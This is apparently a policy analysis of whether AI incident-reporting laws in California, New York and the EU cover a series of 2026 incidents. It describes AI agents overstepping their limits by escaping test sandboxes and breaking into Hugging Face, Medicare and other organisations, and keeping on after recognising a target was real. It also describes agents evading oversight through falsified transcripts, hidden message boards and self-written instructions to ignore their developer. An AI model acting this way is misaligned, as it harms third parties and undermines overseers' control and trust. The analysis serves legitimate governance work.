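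On the other hand, the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists both as possible causes of catastrophe, though the agents acted on too small a scale to cause one. OpenAI wrote in August that the incident was evidence that highly capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" without proper safeguards, and that models' capabilities now made loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

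Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely made much difference to what agents did. This suggests that developers can't rely on a model to follow rules just because it appears to understand them.

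OpenAI could argue that the danger was specific to tests with reduced safeguards, which it has since tightened. It reported that, in a later version of the test, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. That result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about internal use, which SB 53 covers, because OpenAI had been running a very capable model internally without those protections.

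Even if people agreed on the facts, they could disagree about the word "materially". Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had estimated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of its agents causing a catastrophe, and raised this to 1 in 1,000 because of the attack. The risk would be ten times greater, which sounds material, but it would have risen by only 0.09 percentage points, and the chance of no catastrophe would still be 99.9%. The law does not specify which comparison to use. Such an increase should surely count when the harm is fifty deaths or more, but a company's lawyers could credibly argue that it does not.

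So there is a reasonable case that all five conditions were met. The first four look easier to satisfy after METR's report than they did in July. The fifth is still a matter of judgement, and OpenAI was the first to make that judgement.

Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to help the government determine whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the law requires a report only if that is already established. In this case, it took independent researchers six days with OpenAI's records, and about $400,000 worth of AI computing, to produce the public evidence of concealment that Arnold and Llerena had lacked.

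### When would a report have been due?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery. If the attack did count, the deadline depends on which of several discoveries started the clock.

| Date of discovery | What OpenAI learned | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a test are using the package service as a message board | 12 July |
| 5 July | Someone has administrator-level control of the package service | 20 July |
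| 20 July | OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August |
| 26 August, at the latest | METR reports that agents falsified transcripts | 10 September |

The June date is hard to defend, because a message board alone is not deception. The 5 July date is easier to defend, because by the following day OpenAI understood the flaw well enough to notify the maker of the package software. A report on 20 July would have reached Cal OES only one day before OpenAI's public announcement, but it could have described a breach of OpenAI's controls that outsiders did not know about. With either of the later dates, Cal OES would have received the report after newspapers had published the main facts.

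### Cal OES's answer

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that the law was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company.

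The spokesperson's statement is true, but it doesn't settle whether the law covers this incident. In Mission Local's report, neither Snow nor the spokesperson said which condition the attack failed to meet. The word "threshold" suggests that Snow was thinking of the amount of harm or the increase in risk. He spoke sixteen days before METR published its evidence that agents had falsified their transcripts, so he may not have had the facts that most strengthen the deception argument.

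OpenAI has acted as if the law would need to change to cover such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that on 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53's definition already applies to unreleased models, but the proposal would add a concern with harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face. The deception category does not cover such harm.

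Cal OES's view matters in practice because companies report to it, but the state attorney general or a court could interpret the deception category differently. The attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and the current one, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

The case is a poor guide to how many misalignment incidents the law will miss. It became public because the agents attacked a company that detected them and disclosed the attack. Reporting laws matter most when there is no outside victim. For example, outsiders might never have heard of the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May if the later attack had not happened. One case also cannot show how Cal OES would respond to a company that filed a report when it was unclear whether the law required one.

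Cal OES judged that the attack was not reportable, even though it lasted several days and involved hundreds of agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. Other companies now have a reason to conclude that less serious incidents are not reportable either. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards, in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

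### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it could be triggered in several ways. He had an interest in saying so, since he was running for Congress and critics had called that bill science fiction. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

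He is probably right about the kinds of event covered. The attack easily fits two events on SB 1047's list, unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failure of controls. Nobody asked the agents to leave their sandbox or break into Hugging Face, and the controls that should have stopped them failed more than once. SB 1047 would not have required proof that the agents meant to deceive OpenAI, and METR's distinction between fooling a scorer and fooling a person would not have mattered.

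But the bill counted such an event only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a large-scale disaster. Arnold and Llerena found a condition close to this one the hardest to satisfy in SB 53, though SB 1047 did not say that the increase had to be "material". OpenAI could have argued, as it can now, that a break-in with limited losses is not evidence of a coming disaster. Wiener is therefore a little too confident, because the bill would have removed most of OpenAI's arguments against reporting but not this one, which is a good one.

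SB 1047 might have made more difference because it required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and neither requirement depended on classifying an incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor would have had grounds to ask why OpenAI let a test continue after its staff traced an alert to it on 27 June. But an annual audit might not have caught this in the eleven days before agents began the July escape.

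## Which events must be reported in the European Union, and what has been filed?

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack that Cal OES considered below California's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The responsible regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. EU law lists different events from the state laws, and a voluntary code adds others.

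### Two duties, one of them postponed

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report *serious incidents*. They use the same term but bind different companies.

Article 55(1)(c) binds providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the EU category for the most capable models. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice written for these companies. The experts who led its drafting assumed that the rules would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

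These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, sets no deadline in days. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

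Article 73 binds providers of *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that sorts job applications. It is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety legislation. The European Parliament had proposed both dates, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of Article 55.

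The Commission's most detailed guidance concerns the postponed duty under Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes these draft guidelines, which the Commission released for consultation in September 2025. They do not cover reports under Article 55. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that they also assume one system fails on one occasion. That assumption would fit the Hugging Face attack badly, since hundreds of agents took part over three days.

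### A definition written for systems

Both duties rely on one definition. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
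- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is in some ways much broader than the state definition. Property damage well below $1 billion can count, so the hypothetical bookkeeping model that moved $2 million of a customer's money might well have caused a serious incident. The fundamental-rights category requires no physical damage. If an agent copied a hospital's patient records, the copying might infringe data-protection law even if nobody used them.

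In another way, the EU definition is narrower, because an incident must lead to one of the listed harms. Nothing on the list corresponds to the deception category in the state laws. The definition would exclude near misses, as well as a model that secretly disabled its developer's monitoring for a month and did nothing else.

The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 binds providers of *models*. GPT-5.6 Sol is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system because it combines a model with an interface and other software for using it.

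A provider might therefore argue that a model by itself can't have a serious incident, but I doubt a court would accept this, because it would leave the duty in Article 55 with almost nothing to apply to. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create obligations. In any case, an AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, and that combination looks a lot like a system.

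Article 55 does not specify how much a model must have contributed to an incident before its provider has to report it. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling tool that a small software company built on a frontier model, and the tool cancels an urgent operation. The malfunction occurred in the small company's system. The frontier developer may not know about it, and may not be able to tell whether its model or the other company's software was at fault.

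### What Commitment 9 adds

The voluntary Code of Practice addresses some of these gaps. A company that signs it can rely on it to show compliance with Article 55, while a company that does not sign must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter covers a model's involvement in serious incidents, so the difference between models and systems matters less.

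Signatories agree first to consider ways of finding out about incidents. They can follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems. These methods would be better at detecting harm to customers than misbehavior by an agent on the developer's own servers, which journalists and users can't access.

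The chapter's preamble says companies are expected to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time a company learns of the harm. It also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but asks whether the principle will hold in practice.

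The initial report has to contain:

- the dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and the available material on its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

A fuller account follows, with an analysis of the root cause that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also includes any related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model in use, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses under the Code, but only after a serious incident and only if they seem connected to it.

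The root-cause analysis is the part most likely to distinguish misalignment from an ordinary malfunction, but the first report, which has the shortest deadline, does not include it.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
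| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the company can't wait for proof. If the incident continues, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

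On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. The form's fields correspond to the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Before using the form, a company must still decide whether it has had a serious incident.

### Does the cybersecurity category cover a model acting alone?

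The category expressly includes cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from the company's control, whether by theft or by the model copying itself out. An event can qualify without a human attacker, an injured person, or proof that the model deceived anyone. This provision is the most likely of the EU rules to produce reports of misalignment before a disaster.

The legal basis for requiring reports of cybersecurity breaches is less secure, because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among its harms. A company could argue that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it leads to one of the four listed harms, and that the Code only sets a deadline for breaches that already qualify. Under that reading, if a model copied its weights to an outside server, the company would not have to report it until the copy caused one of those harms, much as under the California law.

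The Code gives cybersecurity breaches a shorter deadline than deaths, which suggests that a breach must be reported even if it causes no other harm. Companies that sign the Code have promised to follow it, but a company that has not signed could reasonably argue from the Act's own list that a breach alone need not be reported. The Code also does not define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious".

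The attack on Hugging Face fits the category well. OpenAI's investigators linked the company's agents to it on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due on 25 July. If California's SB 53 had required a report, it would have been due on 4 August, counting from the same date.

### What companies told Brussels in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic first told the Commission about their summer incidents informally, before they told the public. In Anthropic's incidents, which were similar to OpenAI's, Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relies on Reuters, quotes a Commission official who said the two companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally". The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

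At the time, the reporting duty was in force, but the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaching it. The early briefings show that OpenAI and Anthropic thought it worthwhile to inform the Commission, but the regulator was about to become more powerful, so the companies may have wanted to stay on good terms with it.

The next case became known through four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, they counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. The agents stored results on the wiki, exchanged links and answers, and left clues for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the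 site. During the same weeks, OpenAI's agents were using the company's internal package service as a message board.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000. According to the article, Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they said anything publicly. The monitoring in place had not caught it.

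It is unclear whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident. When asked about it, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and ABC Color both understood him to mean a report on the wiki incident. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident.

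The accounts would be consistent if Regnier was confirming the Hugging Face report when he was asked about the wiki, and his quoted words do not name the incident reported. But the context suggests that he meant the wiki incident, since he had just said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" under discussion. He also declined to give the date of the report, which matters because the Act's test is whether the company delayed unduly. The case is therefore uncertain evidence that the EU duty leads companies to report harmless misalignment.

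If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it is unclear which deadline applied. As The Next Web points out, nobody had stolen anything or demonstrated measurable harm. The agents mostly wrote on a website that anyone could edit. Attempts to exploit the site's flaws might count as a cyberattack, which has a five-day deadline, but the Code requires a serious breach, and an unsuccessful attempt may not be one.

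Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

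Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. That seems plausible, but the silence does not show that OpenAI broke the law. If the company's account is right, there was no breach and no listed harm. If the researchers are right, there may have been an attempted attack, but the rules are vague about when an attempt is serious.

### The AI Office asks for more

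Since August the AI Office has also been able to demand information without waiting for a company to classify an event. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to a larger group of more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some news reports mentioned only the larger number, so readers could think the Commission had questioned all of these companies about dangerous incidents.

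These requests are legally binding, and a provider of general-purpose models that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first failure to report in California or New York.

Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Next Web, which had not independently verified the report, published a summary of it by Constantin (*AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). According to the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.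 Also on 14 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that the office had begun enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies.

By late November the questions had become more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a report that the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission had also asked about claims that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

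The first of those questions suggests that the AI Office does not regard the reports as a complete picture. If companies were formally reporting every incident that interested the Commission, it would already have a good idea of the number. The Commission may be asking about events below the legal threshold, so companies have not necessarily failed to report anything they were required to.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

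Unlike the California law, the EU duty does not cover research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service (Article 2(8) of the Act). Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the attack likely falls outside the reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, and he reads Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to providers of models on the market. He considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

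By contrast, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that this attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The case for reporting is easiest to make from the models that took part, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that this model is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider must report serious incidents. Only about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. If the same share held among the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about 35 of them were using a model on the EU market. If OpenAI had run the same test only on its research model, this argument for reporting would not apply, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

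Under another argument, the research model would be covered too, because the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions and the agents did reach the real world. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how the exclusion applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained. The Act's wording makes it hard to count an escape as real-world testing, because it defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

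Still, under the narrow reading, a company would lose the exclusion if it deliberately tested an agent on outside systems but keep it if the agent reached the same systems because its sandbox failed. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted poor containment to reduce a company's duties.

The Act offers some further support for covering development. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and Recital 115 mentions incidents that development causes. The Code also refers to development before a model reaches the market. But these provisions apply to providers, and it is not clear that a company is the provider of a model it never releases. They therefore give stronger support for covering a model's escape during testing if the company later releases the model than if it only ever uses the model internally.

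For the Hugging Face attack, I find Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion more convincing than Küsters's because of GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters is right to worry about models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's decision to notify the Commission doesn't settle whether it had to, since a company can report out of caution without accepting that the law requires it.

### More break-ins, less deception

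The five hypothetical events used for the state laws show where the EU rules differ. The EU column applies to a company that has signed the Code and an event with a sufficient connection to the EU.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights. Nobody is hurt. | No | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model is on the market |
| A model in a chemical plant ignores commands to stop, and one worker is burned. | Probably | Yes, if the burn is serious |
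| A model doing a customer's bookkeeping moves $2 million to its own account and lies about it. | No | Probably, as serious harm to property |
| In a test built to see whether a model will switch off its monitoring, it does so and denies it. | No | No |
| A model in internal use copies its weights to an outside server and falsifies the log. | Probably | Disputed if the model is unreleased |

The EU duty covers misalignment without physical harm more often than the state laws do, but mainly when the model breaks into a system, escapes or takes money. This advantage comes more from the Code than from the wording of the Act, and much of it disappears for companies that have not signed the Code and for models used only internally.

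The short record from 2026 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI notified EU authorities of an attack that California's regulator thought fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and may or may not have filed one on the wiki incident, which caused little or no harm. Outside researchers revealed both incidents.

The EU's reporting rules are broader than California's, except on deception by models. Suppose a developer catches a released model falsifying the logs that its monitors read, and stops it before it does anything else. California would require a report if the developer accepted that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU probably would not require one, because the episode caused none of the listed harms and no serious security breach.

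## Will companies notice incidents and classify them as reportable?

Under these laws, the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident (California), determines or reasonably believes that one occurred (New York), or becomes aware that its model was involved in one (EU). A developer that misses an incident because it never reads its agents' logs therefore doesn't have to report it.

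A court might decide that "discovering" an incident includes what a careful company should have found, but SB 53 does not specify this. Mondaq's legal briefing *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the law's key undefined terms and tells companies' lawyers to define it. Companies therefore initially decide when their own duty to report begins.

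### How long companies took to notice

OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin rereading the records of its own hacking tests two days later. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, the model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and these six runs made up three incidents.

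Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that supplied the tests.

- In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
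- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

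Google's case also involved Irregular and a fictional company with a real namesake. In May, a Gemini model broke into one company by guessing passwords and into two others using credentials it found online. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Google said nothing publicly until the newspaper asked in September. By then it had told the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, though it is unclear when.

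OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell the Australian government about a breach by one of its agents. On 18 June, an internal agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model read patient records.

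| Case | Event | Developer knew | Who noticed first | Victims told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, rereading old test runs | 27 July | 30 July |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | End of July | Irregular | Unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, rereading old runs | 10 September | Late September |
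| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | Already knew | 21 July |

In the first three cases, the developers learned of the breach late mostly because nobody was looking. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for roughly three to four months, Google's for about two to three months, and the Medicare breach for up to eight weeks. Once the companies knew, Anthropic took six days to tell the public, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and Google took about seven weeks to say anything publicly.

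### What a deadline would have changed

None of these break-ins was clearly reportable under SB 53, because the models attacked outsiders and did limited damage. If the Medicare breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, California's rule would have required a report by 27 August, 70 days after the breach, and New York's by 15 August, 58 days after it. New York's much stricter deadline would have brought the report forward by 12 days, but 55 days would already have passed before OpenAI discovered the breach.

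Short deadlines still push companies to report before they have all the facts. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as having learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". New York's reasonable-belief trigger also encourages companies to report on partial information.

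Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time. An alarm had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. So a 72-hour rule is workable for a company that monitors its agents while they run, but a company that reviews old logs every few months could comply and still report an incident months after it happened.

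The table probably makes companies look better at noticing incidents than they usually are. Anthropic and OpenAI started their reviews after the Hugging Face attack, and Irregular alerted Google in the same weeks. Nobody had found the April, May and June break-ins before then. If Hugging Face's staff had missed the intruders in July, all these cases might still be unknown. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

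Some incidents take even longer to surface. On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour. The oldest was from October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to a public site so that it could cite the file as a source. Going by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI appears to have discovered this case on 25 May 2026, seven months after it happened and almost four months before publishing it.

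An organisation with no duty to report is sometimes the first to learn of an incident. Irregular knew about Gemini's break-ins before Google did. In August, OpenAI described another test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. The state laws apply only to developers. An outside tester can send Cal OES a report, as any member of the public can, but a firm that depends on AI companies for business has obvious reasons to tell only its client.

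### Who decides whether it counts

The developer does, at least at first, and the three companies described rather similar events in different ways.

Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that surrounds a model.) It argued that its models believed they were in a simulation and that none pursued a goal of its own. That is a fair reading of most of the runs, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it recognised that its target was a real company. Google compared its case to a bug bounty programme, in which researchers look for flaws and report them, and said it didn't need to disclose the incident because the model had done no harm. The comparison is weak because bug hunters normally know whose systems they are attacking. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company,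 replied that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". OpenAI's email to Services Australia was about a "security vulnerability", and Kwon later said that staff had seen the matter as a technical situation.

These descriptions probably made no legal difference, since SB 53 would not have covered the events however they were described. Descriptions would matter in a borderline case, such as one that OpenAI disclosed in September. On 9 August the company discovered that an unreleased model had been inserting instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work. Some of these were instructions to ignore messages from its developer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

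When a model writes itself permission to ignore its developer, its behavior is at least close to SB 53's deception category. It is debatable whether the model deceived anyone and whether its behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI had decided that both were true, and the other conditions were met, its report to Cal OES would have been due on 24 August. It published the case on 16 September. A company that decides an incident is not reportable does not have to tell the state that it considered the question.

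OpenAI announced a procedure for these decisions on the same day. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. These would include incidents like those involving Medicare and Hugging Face, which outsiders most want to hear about quickly. The procedure improves on what OpenAI admits were "ad hoc" disclosures, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, but it is voluntary and employees still make the decisions. SB 53's whistleblower rules give some protection to an employee who thinks a decision was wrong.

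### What reporting costs a company

California's maximum fine is small, at $1 million, though an earlier draft of SB 53 allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a hacked company could not sue a developer under SB 53 for failing to report the incident.

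Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for misalignment. Two days of searching cost as much as the maximum fine for a single failure to report, so companies are unlikely to be searching because they fear the fine.

Reporting also carries legal risk. Breaking into a computer can be a crime, and a report records what happened, when the company knew and what it did next. Prosecutors or victims might use those facts in cases under other laws. After OpenAI admitted to the Medicare breach, the Australian government began considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

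As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, and that hiding it would cost $80 million plus a $1 million fine if the story came out. A purely self-interested company would report if it thought the chance of exposure was above about 25% (20/81). Restoring the $10 million fine would lower that threshold only to about 22% (20/90). If confidential treatment of the report halved the cost of reporting, the threshold with the $1 million fine would be about 12% (10/81).

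With these numbers, confidentiality encourages reporting much more than a tenfold increase in the fine does. The real figures are unknown, but the Medicare example suggests that *H* can be well above *R*. Much of the anger in Australia was about OpenAI's delay, and Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise for it.

The chance of exposure depends on the kind of incident. Google had to consider that three breached companies, a contractor or a newspaper might reveal its incident. If a model falsifies a log inside the company that built it, only a few engineers may know. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to stay silent about the events that the deception category is meant to bring out.

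### Does careful monitoring get punished?

Because the duty to report covers only incidents a company knows about, a company can reduce its reports by making its models safer or by monitoring them less. If two developers' models each cause 20 reportable incidents in a year, one developer might read its logs closely and report 16, while the other catches and reports only two. Judged by the number of reports, the careless developer would look eight times safer, and it would give the attorney general far less to investigate.

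Real counts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. Anthropic's models may be better behaved, or the two companies may have run their agents or searched for incidents differently.

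However, companies have other reasons to monitor their AI systems. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will want to know what the agent does there. An insurer that covers companies against hacking has a reason to ask for logs before it sets a premium. Large developers have published safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires them to follow those frameworks, so a promise to monitor becomes a legal duty. Developers also need the information for their own work, since a model that cheats on a test makes the result unreliable.

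This argument has considerable merit. Anthropic and OpenAI carried out expensive reviews that no reporting deadline required, and Anthropic published its findings within a week. But customers mostly care about the product they are using, and all four cases in the table happened in training or testing, which customers don't see. Insurers have more reason to care about tests, provided that the policy covers them. Each company writes its own framework and can promise as little monitoring as it likes. These pressures probably ensure that companies monitor something, but they do much less to ensure that developers look closely at models only they can see.

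### The compliance record so far

At the August hearing where Cal OES explained that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local reports that she also said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for incident reports.

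A company that files nothing may have had no reportable incident, may have failed to notice one, or may have decided that it didn't count. It may also not be covered by the reporting requirement. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that in late January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. More companies may well have qualified since, but confirming this would require figures on how much computing went into each model, which the companies hold.

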